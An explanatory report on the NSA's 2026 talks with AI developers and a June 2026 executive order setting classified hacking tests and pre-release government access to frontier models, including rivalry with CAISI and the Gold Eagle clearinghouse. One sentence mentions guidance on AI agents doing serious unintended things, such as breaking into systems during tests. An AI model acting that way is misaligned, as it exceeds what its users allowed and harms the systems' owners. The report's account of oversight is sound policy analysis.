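# The NSA's talks with AI developers about testing their models

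## What did the NSA's deputy director say, and what did he leave open?

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. On 27 August 2026, its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Bethesda, Maryland, that the agency wanted access to "all the models" and was holding many conversations with the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Those talks stem from two White House directives issued in June 2026. The June executive order (Executive Order 14409) sets up classified tests of how well AI models can hack and a voluntary way for developers to show the government a model before release. The adoption memorandum (National Security Presidential Memorandum 11) directs security agencies to adopt commercial AI faster. Kosiba's remarks relate to both directives, and it is often hard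 to tell which he had in mind.

The most capable AI models are called frontier models. A handful of companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and customers mostly use them over the internet while the models stay on servers the companies control. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that training produces. This difference matters for a phrase like "all the models", because the NSA can download an open-weight model without asking its maker and study it for as long as it likes, but it needs the developer's cooperation to do the same with a closed frontier model. To study a closed model before its release, the agency needs access that the public cannot get.

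### The agency and its second-in-command

The NSA's *Mission & Combat Support*, a page on the agency's website, lists foreign signals intelligence (intelligence from intercepted communications and other electronic signals), cybersecurity, and support for "computer network operations", the official term for hacking and defending networks. So the agency has two missions, breaking into foreign systems and protecting American ones. Someone who finds a flaw in widely used software can exploit it against a foreign network or get it fixed at home, so an AI model that finds such flaws quickly is useful for both missions.

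The NSA is part of the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself. Defense One (2025) put the agency's workforce at 39,000, citing a fact sheet from the state of Maryland, and reported that it had gaps in its leadership and an acting director. Kosiba's appointment as deputy director on 9 January 2026 filled one of those gaps. The deputy director is the agency's senior civilian. According to NSA (2026), the press release announcing the appointment, he oversees how the agency carries out its strategy, sets policy, guides operations and manages the senior civilian staff.

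The June executive order leaves it to the NSA's director, not Kosiba, to determine whether a model's hacking ability passes the classified threshold. The director is Gen. Joshua Rudd, who testified to a House subcommittee in April as head of both the NSA and US Cyber Command, the military's command for cyber operations, according to DVIDS's *War Department Leaders Testify on Challenges, Priorities Facing Intelligence Enterprise* (2026). Kosiba can speak with authority about what the agency wants and whom it is talking to, but his conference remarks are not rulings on any particular model.

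He has spent most of his career in offensive cyber operations. He was technical director of the targeting office in Tailored Access Operations, the NSA's hacking unit, and later spent three years as chief of Computer Network Operations. In between, he was the agency's liaison chief in Canberra and deputy director of its Commercial Solutions Center. Potomac Officers Club's *NSA Deputy Director to Discuss Offensive & Defensive Cyber Operations*, an announcement from a company that runs events for government contractors, also lists seven years of digital forensics at the FBI and a job in 2022 and 2023 as chief executive of Bracket F, a subsidiary of the cyber firm Redacted. The announcement is promotional and emphasizes his knowledge of how to get a commercial product "through NSA's door", but the official describing the talks does have experience both running hacking operations and working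 for a cyber company.

### What he said in Bethesda

Kosiba spoke at the Intelligence & National Security Summit, which two associations, AFCEA and INSA, hold for officials and contractors. INSA (2026) lists him on a "Strategic Priorities Panel" with senior officials from the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs the country's spy satellites. INSA's summary of the panel covers commercial technology, AI that helps analysts process growing volumes of data, the need for human judgment, and faster purchasing. It does not mention testing models for danger.

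Two news reports carry Kosiba's remarks. In *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, DiMolfetta (2026), writing for the government technology news site Nextgov/FCW, quotes the phrase "access to all the models" and reports Kosiba's statement about conversations with frontier companies. GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China* quotes a slightly different, longer version of the line: "we want access to all models, and we're going to take advantage of that".

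The second half of Kosiba's sentence matters more than the missing "the", because taking advantage of a model sounds like using it. GovCIO Media places the line in a passage about the NSA "surging" its acquisition and development of AI. Kosiba had just said that the agency had used AI for decades and that the change was in what the new models can do.

Kosiba also said that a human will always need to "double-, triple-check" that the agency's use of the technology complies with the law, according to Bennet (2026) in *Tim Kosiba*, a summary for the trade site ExecutiveGov. GovCIO Media likewise reports that rules can govern some of what machines do but that NSA staff give final approval. Kosiba added that a model cannot replace an analyst's creative thinking.

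This promise is about the NSA's own use of AI, not how the agency would judge a developer's model. Kosiba doesn't explain in either account who does the checking or what happens when a check fails. Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026) reported that less than two weeks later, David Imbordino, head of the agency's cybersecurity directorate, told another conference that the NSA was looking at AI to "triage so much more" of the data it collects. Triage means deciding what an analyst sees first, or at all. The promise is therefore more limited than it seems, because checking a model's output, even three times, doesn't show what the model passed over.

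### What he did not say

Kosiba did not name any companies or identify the models that the NSA already uses. He also did not confirm that any developer had handed over a model before its public release. Neither account reports him saying whether the testing programme under the June executive order was already running.

Some of what he left out, including the name of at least one company, had already been reported. In May, three months before the panel, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had authorised the NSA to keep using an advanced Anthropic model even though the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain threat. The newspaper cited unnamed US officials, who also said that Anthropic and the government were finalising a classified contract.

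The question about unreleased models stayed open longer. In December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, on the news site Axios, that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. He names no source for this. If he is right, some developers let the agency examine models before release, but his report does not establish whether any had done so by the day Kosiba spoke.

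Intelligence officials normally leave things out, so his omissions neither confirm nor deny anything. "Many conversations" could include anything from a first phone call to the last round of a contract negotiation, and is consistent with every frontier developer having signed up or with none having done so.

### Three things "access" can mean

The meaning of Kosiba's remark depends mostly on the word "access," which he did not define. DiMolfetta's report listed three possible meanings, which Bennet repeats. The list is the reporter's own, and there is no sign that Kosiba had these options in mind.

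- **Use through a company's service.** The NSA sends its questions to a model on the developer's servers, much as a business customer does. The developer keeps the model, decides which version runs and can withdraw it. Unless the two sides agree otherwise, the developer may also be able to see what the agency asks, which is awkward for an agency whose questions are themselves secret.
- **A copy inside a government environment.** The model runs on computers that the government controls, if need be with no connection to the outside. The agency can then put classified material into it. The developer has to trust the government to keep the copy from thieves, and the government has to find the chips to run it on.
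- **Security testing of classified networks.** The NSA sets a model to look for weaknesses in the government's own secret systems, so that people can repair them before a foreign hacker finds them.

The last item involves using the model to test the network. Under the June executive order, officials test the model itself to find out how well it can hack. None of the three items describes that kind of test directly. Officials could run it through the company's service or on a government copy of the model, and the choice would affect what they could learn. The company's service may have filters that block dangerous requests, while a government copy could let officials examine the model without those filters, if the developer agreed.

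The arrangements also differ in what they require of the developer. Selling the NSA an account on an existing service is ordinary business, but handing over a copy of an unreleased frontier model means sharing one of the company's most valuable assets. The adoption memorandum addresses the risk of theft, at least in general terms. Government Executive (2026) reported that it directs senior officials, including Rudd, to work with companies on security measures to prevent advanced models from being stolen or copied. "Access to all the models" could therefore mean routine subscriptions, or a degree of government insight into unreleased AI that few companies would readily grant.

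### Testing a model and acquiring one

Testing and acquisition are separate aims. An agency tests a model to learn whether it is dangerous, for instance whether it could break into a well-defended network without help. It makes sense to do this before release, while the developer can still add safeguards or hold the model back. According to Defense One's summary of the June executive order, developers can volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before a model goes to other trusted partners, the organisations that get it ahead of the public. When an agency acquires a model to use, it wants a product that will be reliable for years, is reasonably priced and is permitted to handle secret data, and it can wait until that product is on sale.

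At the NSA the two aims are hard to separate, because great skill at hacking is both the danger being tested for and a reason for the agency to want the model. A month with an unreleased model could serve both aims. A developer in talks with the agency may be dealing with both a tester and a prospective customer.

The press coverage conflated the aims from the start. DiMolfetta's report appeared at midday on the day of the panel, and Defense One, a sister publication, also ran it. The subheading says that the agency is taking a key role in the government's voluntary model-testing programme, while the headline is about wanting access to models, which may be a different matter.

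Bennet's summary for ExecutiveGov followed a day later and is based on DiMolfetta's report, which it links to. The title shown by search engines is about the NSA discussing "AI Model Testing With Developers", while the title on the page is about a push for access to commercial models. According to the search description, the approach "aligns with a White House directive on AI adoption". In the body, under a subheading about procurement, Bennet reports Kosiba as saying that the discussions serve to carry out the directive on voluntary testing. A reader who saw only the search result would think the directive was about adoption.

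ExecutiveGov was also an interested party. Its article carried an advertisement for a conference on 24 September at which Kosiba was to speak, and the organiser, the Potomac Officers Club, belongs to the same publishing group. GovCon Wire, which published *4 Ways Tim Kosiba & the NSA Are Countering Chinese Intel* (Host, 2026) two days before the panel, is part of that group too. These ties are no reason to doubt the quotations, but they may help explain why a summary for contractors dwelt on what the NSA wants to buy.

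INSA's list of press coverage makes the story look more widely reported than it was, because it includes DiMolfetta's headline twice, under Nextgov and Breaking Defense. The second is probably a mistake for Defense One. Only GovCIO Media's account is clearly independent of DiMolfetta's, and it points towards acquisition.

Kosiba's other public remarks that month were consistent with this. A week before Bethesda, he spoke at TechNet Augusta, a military technology conference. Breaking Defense's *‘Hot competition’: NSA deputy sounds alarm on China threat, AI race* reports that he called AI an enabler that changes warfare "both on the offensive and defensive sides" and said that agentic AI (models that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision) was already part of current engagements. AFCEA's *NSA Motivated by Threat Posed by China*, which covers the same speech, reports that he wanted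 to make it "easier" for industry to do business with the NSA, and that the agency was using a flexible type of contract for its most urgent work. Neither article mentions testing models before release.

Kosiba most likely meant both using the models and testing them. He seems to have been thinking mainly of use when he spoke of "all the models", and testing seems to have been part of the conversations with frontier companies. This is a guess based on two partial accounts.

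### The missing recording

A video would show what question Kosiba was answering, but neither organiser lists one. INSA's page links to photographs and press articles, and AFCEA's *2026 Intelligence & National Security Summit Coverage* offers articles and a general pointer to YouTube. The AFCEA magazine article on the panel, *Intel Community Revolutionizes System Development and Acquisition Strategies*, quotes only the speakers from the NRO and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. NRO (2026) published an official account of its speaker's remarks the same day, but the NSA seems to have published nothing similar for Kosiba.

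The keynote on 24 September was his next obvious chance to say more. In its announcement, the Potomac Officers Club suggested that he might cover how the NSA vets and adopts commercial technology, and listed agentic AI as a possible topic, but did not mention the June executive order or the testing of unreleased models. There appears to be no published transcript or press report of the speech.

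## Why was the NSA chosen to judge AI models?

The White House does not appear to have said publicly why it chose the NSA's director to judge models' hacking ability, and the June executive order gives no reasons. Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed officials and industry people who talked to reporters in the spring of 2026, while the debate was still going on, and some of them presumably had a stake in it. According to their fairly consistent accounts, an Anthropic model alarmed people in government, and national security officials then pressed for spy agencies to take a larger part in testing, which a small Commerce Department office was already doing.

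### The model Anthropic held back

In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because the model was so good at hacking. According to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, Mythos found more than 10,000 zero-days (flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about) across every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic instead offered the model to a small group of technology companies and financial institutions, under the name Project Glasswing, so they could look for security holes. A public version with extra guardrails followed in June.

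Access within the government was haphazard. Sabin (2026) reported on 28 April in *Future of Cybersecurity*, an Axios newsletter, that the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing office had the model, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) did not. CISA protects civilian federal networks and helps protect critical infrastructure.

The White House was improvising too. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) cites press reports that the White House stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies, on national security grounds. It did not scrutinize OpenAI's plans for GPT-5.5 as closely, although tests by OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute put that model almost level with Mythos. Kahn calls this a kind of ad hoc licensing for a single model. An executive order offered a way to settle who would examine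 the next model.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of its standards institute, NIST, was an obvious candidate. It already tested models before release, but in April it had trouble keeping a director. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) and other outlets reported that the administration pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the post. Sabin, citing The Washington Post, gives his past work with Anthropic as the reason. Chris Fall replaced him.

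### The fight over the draft

Policy changed almost daily in early May. *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, a column by Uren (2026) on the legal site Lawfare, describes a week in which Politico reported that the administration was considering vetting models before release, and the administration distanced itself from tighter regulation two days later. Meanwhile, the White House's national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was proposing an evaluation centre inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the spy agencies. Commerce officials resisted. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, a Washington Post report by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, quotes one person who called the dispute between Commerce officials and national security aides a "knife fight".

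CAISI seems to have suffered an early setback. On 5 May it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, but within days the announcement had disappeared from the web. Uren, relying on the Post, attributes this to "sensitivity" at the White House. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the address showed an error message and later redirected to CAISI's home page. There is no sign that the agreements themselves lapsed.

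Trump's economic advisers and his political staff also disagreed with each other. Kevin Hassett, who runs the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the one the Food and Drug Administration uses for medicines. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, rebuked him on social media.

Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* cited several unnamed people who described the draft order in the week of its planned signing. The order would let developers offer models for testing before release, and the NSA would potentially handle the classified part of the testing. The article took this as a sign that the administration preferred the intelligence community to lead. The NSA referred questions to the White House, where an official called talk of possible orders speculation.

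The signing was due on 21 May, and some invited executives were already on their way to Washington when Trump called it off. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to hinder the American lead over China. That is the only explanation on the record. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) adds, citing unnamed sources, that since the previous evening he had spoken with Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, his former AI adviser. Musk and Zuckerberg both run companies that build advanced models, and the reports do not specify what either objected to.

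More is known about Sacks's reasons, though only indirectly. According to Kahn, Politico reported that Sacks feared the voluntary testing would work as a licensing regime in practice and slow releases, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Earlier that week, he had reportedly indicated that he would not stand in the way. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, also writes that Sacks dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted", but Axios attributes those words to an unnamed source.

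Other complaints were narrower. The draft let the government see a model up to 90 days before the developer gave it to other partners, and some in the industry wanted that cut to 14. One industry source asked Axios why the Treasury should lead on finding and fixing software flaws, which CISA and NIST usually do. The source also asked whether a company that shared a model with the US government could still show it to allied governments for their own safety tests. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured the arrangement.

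None of the reported objections that stopped the signing concerned the NSA. Sacks objected to the testing itself, while people in the industry had narrower objections, to its length and to the Treasury's involvement. The officials who objected to a spy agency taking the lead were in the Commerce Department, and accounts of the calls to Trump do not mention them. This probably explains why the NSA's role did not change during the delay.

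### What changed by 2 June

Trump signed the order in private on 2 June. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, describes the text as nearly identical to a draft Politico had published on 22 May. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, compared the versions and found two notable differences. The period of government access fell from 90 days to 30, and the secretary of commerce was added to the list of officials to consult, whereas the draft had named the head of NIST directly. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had delayed the order only to see practically the same document signed.

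Commerce gained little. The White House's signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the department a say in the design of the tests and of the voluntary framework. But when the NSA's director decides whether a model passes the threshold, the order directs him to consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others from the Department of War, but not Commerce. The order does not mention CAISI at all. Cairncross did not get everything he had asked for either, since the order creates no centre under the director of national intelligence.

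### What each candidate brought

The Commerce Department set up CAISI as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, under President Biden. Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it in June 2025. He complained at the time that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). A notice from NIST (2025) made the renamed office the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI.

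CAISI's best asset was its access to models. NIST's since-vanished announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased leading models. Developers often handed over versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from other agencies could take part through a taskforce that CAISI convened. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings, so the NSA was not the only option for secret testing.

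CAISI was also small. Congress gave it up to $10 million for 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In 2025, CIO Dive reported worries about staff departures and proposed budget cuts at NIST. Kahn thinks CAISI's experts did not necessarily have the classified information needed to judge a model's risks, or the grasp of advanced hacking methods that parts of the security establishment have.

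The NSA had those things, and since 2023 it had also had an AI Security Center, which now goes by the title of its web page, NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*. The office is part of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, where the agency works with private companies, and it advertises a "hacker mindset" applied to defence. Its stated purpose is to protect AI systems from attack and theft, especially those in the defence industry and in the military's and spy agencies' networks. The executive order is about how well an AI system can itself attack, so the office is a less natural home for the new tests than it appears. The people at the NSA who know most about attacking are presumably in the hacking units where Kosiba made his career, and the agency publishes almost nothing about those units.

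Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) reports, citing several people, that the NSA was also already testing Mythos, the model in question. The spy agencies were about to get much more computing power too. In May the White House approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy them AI chips, according to current and former officials quoted in a New York Times report that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried. That money was for spy agencies in general and for using AI models, so it doesn't measure a testing budget, but it is 900 times CAISI's budget for the year.

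### What happened to CAISI

A week after the signing, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the order was being put into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's report, which names Cairncross among the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI was to keep testing models and share its results inside the government. Some officials complained to the Journal that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, but did not confirm or deny the pause.

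On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote about the matter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, with a copy to Gen. Rudd at the NSA (Senator Ted Budd's office, 2026). Budd praised the NSA's expertise and did not ask for the job to go back to Commerce. He wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together, with CAISI free to publish "to the extent possible". Much of his case was about China. CAISI had published research on security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and Budd argued that such work helps American businesses avoid unsafe products. He also thought that open findings were useful to other researchers and to the companies that design tests. The press release's title, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), presents the halt as a fact, but the letter refers only to "reports"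 of one.

Neither man seems to have answered publicly. Three weeks later, however, CAISI published NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on a Chinese open-weight model. Perhaps the pause covered only American developers' models, or perhaps officials made an exception for a Chinese one, whose maker had no confidential access agreement to protect. No official has said which. The assessment was still the newest evaluation on the office's web page late in the year.

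The House science committee voted unanimously on 25 June for a bill to make CAISI more permanent by putting it into law and authorising $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called that sum insufficient. He proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure.

The office kept losing people. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. Until then, NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would run both the office and NIST. He was still running both on 8 November, when ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the office had about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

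By then Commerce was also losing control of CAISI. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information, a technology news site, that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage CAISI. If that is right, Cairncross was already helping to run CAISI when he proposed a rival centre in May and when he reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing in June.

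Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that its findings could be softened to suit the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring CAISI more attention and possibly more money.

In September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). CAISI therefore became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the NSA's centre changed its name to match. We can't infer from either new name which centre does what.

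CAISI officially keeps much of its old role. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists voluntary agreements with developers and gives the office the lead on unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks. The office also still issues guidance, and a draft on measuring how much AI adds to what a person can do is open for comment until 22 February 2027, according to NIST. It also works with the NSA, at least formally. On 20 October, the two centres, CISA and others jointly published ten practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent does serious things its user never intended, such as breaking into a system during a test (NSA, 2026).

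### Spy agency or civilian office

National security officials argued in the spring that intelligence agencies should review any model able to find and exploit flaws by itself before its release, and that a civilian standards body was the wrong place for this work, according to The Next Web, which doesn't name them. The intelligence agencies' skill is hard to dispute, and Uren and Budd accept it, though both wanted CAISI to keep a role. The NSA also says it has "extensive threat insights", meaning it watches what foreign hackers do. That should help an evaluator tell whether a model has come up with something new or repeated what a competent intruder would try anyway.

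Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said in May that it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to such models. He was talking about the NSA having the most capable hacking tools, though people have quoted him in support of its testing role. His argument is a better reason for the NSA to acquire the models than to judge them, and he also wanted the Commerce Department to have a role.

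No one has really argued for secrecy in public. According to the Journal, the instruction to CAISI came amid concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and a detailed report might show an attacker which model to target and what to ask it. Budd made some concession to the case for secrecy by listing theft by foreign adversaries among the risks and asking for publication only as far as possible.

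If a model's score is classified, nobody outside the government and the developers can use it or check the methods behind it. CAISI's full 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds that the model is about as good at hacking as an Anthropic model released four months earlier, and that its safeguards allow it to help write attack code. A company considering GLM-5.2 can use those findings, and an outside researcher can examine the methods and disagree.

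Budd wrote that the leading American developers had come to rely on NIST's experts, and the developers did trust them enough to send over models with safeguards removed. OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI in the week that Trump signed the order. But OpenAI and Anthropic had also favoured the May draft that gave the NSA classified testing, so they do not seem to have seen CAISI and the NSA as alternatives. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions. Her point became a weaker argument for CAISI once its staff began reporting to the White House.

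Uren pointed out that AI companies worry their models could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, which is outside the NSA's field. He thought the intelligence agencies should take part in assessments but not be in charge of them. The order partly avoids the problem, because the NSA's classified tests cover only hacking. The other dangers stay with CAISI, which in November had an acting director and $10 million a year.

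## What testing arrangement did the June executive order create?

Section 3 of the June executive order sets out the testing arrangement in less than a page of the Federal Register. It gave officials 60 days to build the classified hacking tests and design the voluntary framework. The White House finished the framework in August but has not published it, so nearly everything outsiders know about it comes from unnamed people who attended a briefing or heard about the briefing.

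### Who designs the tests and who decides

The executive order divides the work among several officials, who vary by task. Where it names a department, it often also names the agency head through whom the department must act, which is how it gives the NSA a role.

| Task | Who does it | Whom they consult |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the classified benchmarks and the voluntary framework | The treasury secretary, the NSA's director (for the secretary of war) and CISA's director (for the secretary of homeland security) | The national cyber director (for the White House chief of staff), the president's science adviser and NIST's director (for the commerce secretary) |
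| Determining the threshold for a covered frontier model | The NSA's director | The national cyber director, the science adviser, CISA's director and others from the Department of War |
| Forming a clearinghouse for software flaws | The treasury secretary | The national cyber director, the NSA's director and CISA's director |

A benchmark is a set of tasks on which testers score a model, and here the tasks concern hacking. The federal government had previously relied on the amount of computing power used to train a model. *New AI Executive Order*, a note for developers from the law firm Jenner & Block, suggests that the order could signal a shift toward relying on what a model can do. That seems sensible for hacking, since a newer model can outperform an older one that took more computing power to train.

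The order's wording leaves some doubt about what the NSA's director decides. Officials must "determine the threshold" at which a model counts as a covered frontier model, and the next sentence gives "such a determination" to the director. Read literally, this means he sets the threshold. To find out whether a particular model meets it, a developer engages "the Federal Government", and the order names no official for that. The director probably also applies the threshold, since it would be odd for him to set a secret one and leave someone else to apply it. But Axios, citing people briefed on the framework, reported in August that various officials would take part in the review and that no single office would run it.

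The designation determines which models the early-access terms apply to. It does not by itself stop a release, and the order expressly rules out using section 3 to create mandatory licensing. Models are designated for their ability to attack networks, but section 2(c) also provides for their use in defence. It tells CISA to help federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The order gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples.

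### What a developer can ask for and hand over

A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would count as covered. If so, the developer can give the government access to the model for a limited time, and then work with officials to choose the trusted partners who will get access next.

The order sets no time limit for answering the developer's question. It also does not specify how officials could answer without trying the model. They might rely on the developer's own test results or on an early version of the model. The 30-day limit applies only to access to models already covered, so the government could be involved with a model for considerably longer than a month.

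The order calls for "appropriate" requirements when a developer provides access to its model. Confidentiality and nondisclosure terms would stop officials from passing on what they learn. Cybersecurity terms would protect the model from theft by outsiders, and insider-risk terms would protect it from dishonest or careless staff. Intellectual-property terms would protect the developer's ownership and trade secrets. The order also calls for requirements on use but does not specify whether an agency that receives a model for testing, such as the NSA, may also use it in operations.

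Jenner & Block says these protections will be critical for developers who want to keep their models from spreading further. The protections may be only as strong as the agreement behind them, because under its closing provisions the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer whose model leaked from a federal computer would need a contract or some other law to sue.

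People briefed on the framework told Axios that the government would store models in high-security environments, limit employees' access during the review and keep detailed logs of who used them. These measures address theft and snooping. Axios reported no details about the purposes for which an agency may use a model.

### Thirty days before what?

In the order, the period of up to 30 days comes before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", as the law firm McDermott correctly reports in *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Many accounts instead describe the period as running before a model's public launch. Forlini (2026) does so in Fortune, in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, and Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* refers to testing before "wider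 release".

Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to its trusted partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. Under the order's wording, government access could begin on 1 September, 30 days before the partners' access and two months before the public launch. If the 30 days were counted back from the public launch instead, government access would begin on 2 October, a day after the partners'. The order puts the government ahead of the partners but does not fix how long the partners have the model before the public launch.

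Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered the government three days would still comply with the wording. The order does not specify what happens if a developer releases a model to the public without giving partners access first, or whether the government's access ends when the partners' access begins.

Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), from the nonprofit's lawsuit over the framework, overstates the restriction. It describes the period as up to 30 days of "exclusive" access before a developer may provide the model to any other entity. The order does not use the word "exclusive" and mentions only "other trusted partners". A developer that had already shown the model to an outside safety tester would not obviously be breaking the terms.

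In practice, the government may not see models as early as the order allows. At the briefing in August, officials reportedly encouraged companies to share versions as close as possible to public release, rather than early ones. Test results would then be more relevant to the released model, since a model's abilities and safeguards can change during the last weeks of training. But there would be less time to fix problems and, unless the developer delayed the launch, less time for the partners' turn with the model.

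### How developers and officials choose trusted partners

The order directs officials to "collaborate" with developers in selecting trusted partners, in order to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. It sets no selection criteria, maximum number of partners or application procedure for companies. It also does not address whether foreigners can be partners. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether allied governments could qualify. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not respond.

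A list that the government produced in the Protect Democracy case gives the best clue to how selection works. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a summary of that list by the small website Bot Mutiny, describes 28 messages to AI companies, nearly all emails, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The government withheld the messages, saying that the names come from confidential customer lists that had gone to the Office of the National Cyber Director, Cairncross's office in the White House.

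A developer apparently submits a list of customers, and officials tell it which ones may have the model. The two sides collaborate to some extent, but the government seems to make the final decision. Because the developer supplies the list, a hospital or software maker with no existing relationship with it might never be considered.

The messages run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing partners more than a month before they finished the framework. Protect Democracy's complaint says that in June the government let a limited group of "trusted partners" regain access to Anthropic's Mythos 5, which the Commerce Department had forced the company to suspend. The framework seems to have formalized an existing practice. The description "covered model" suggests that the government was treating at least one model as covered, but does not prove that the NSA's director had formally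 applied the classified threshold.

### The clearinghouse, and why early access matters for patching

Trusted partners need a head start because fixing software takes time. Someone has to find a flaw, confirm that it is real, write a patch, check that the patch breaks nothing else and distribute it, and then every customer has to install it. An AI model that is good at hacking speeds up finding flaws more than it speeds up the other steps. Once such a model is public, attackers can use it to look for the same flaws that defenders are trying to fix, while many networks are still running unpatched software.

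In the example above, a company that makes an operating system could use October to search its own code for flaws and send out fixes before the model became public in November. A month might not be long enough to fix a list of flaws like the one Mythos produced.

If ten partners scan the same free software, they may find the same flaw and send ten reports to the same few volunteers. To reduce such duplication, Section 2(d) of the order creates a clearinghouse, in voluntary collaboration with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse coordinates who scans what, finds and confirms flaws, and decides which repairs come first.

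The White House announced the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle, 12 days after the order's deadline. Its press release said that Gold Eagle had already begun to collect and prioritise flaws from across industries (White House, 2026). The release lists the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War as the agencies involved, but names neither the NSA nor any participating company. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* adds that the Treasury houses the operation and that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helped build the platform for receiving reports. A senior official told reporters that engineers from industry and government would decide together what to fix first, and that closed models such as Mythos would help find flaws.

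A store of confirmed but unpatched flaws would be a valuable target for hackers. The official acknowledged the risk and said administrators were still working out how to distribute the information without leaks. Cybersecurity experts quoted in GovCIO's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* said the scheme's success depends on whether companies trust it enough to share what they find.

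That trust depends partly on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability when they share this kind of information. Its protections were due to expire on 30 September 2026, and the official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal. When Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, the Senate had voted to extend the protections to 11 December, but the House's spending bill contained no extension.

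The order does not connect the clearinghouse to the government's 30 days with a model. If NSA staff used an unreleased model in September and found a serious flaw in a common web browser, section 3 would not require them to report it to Gold Eagle. They might do so anyway, and other government rules may apply. But the 30 days when only officials need to have the model help software makers only if officials pass on what they find.

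### The framework of August 2026

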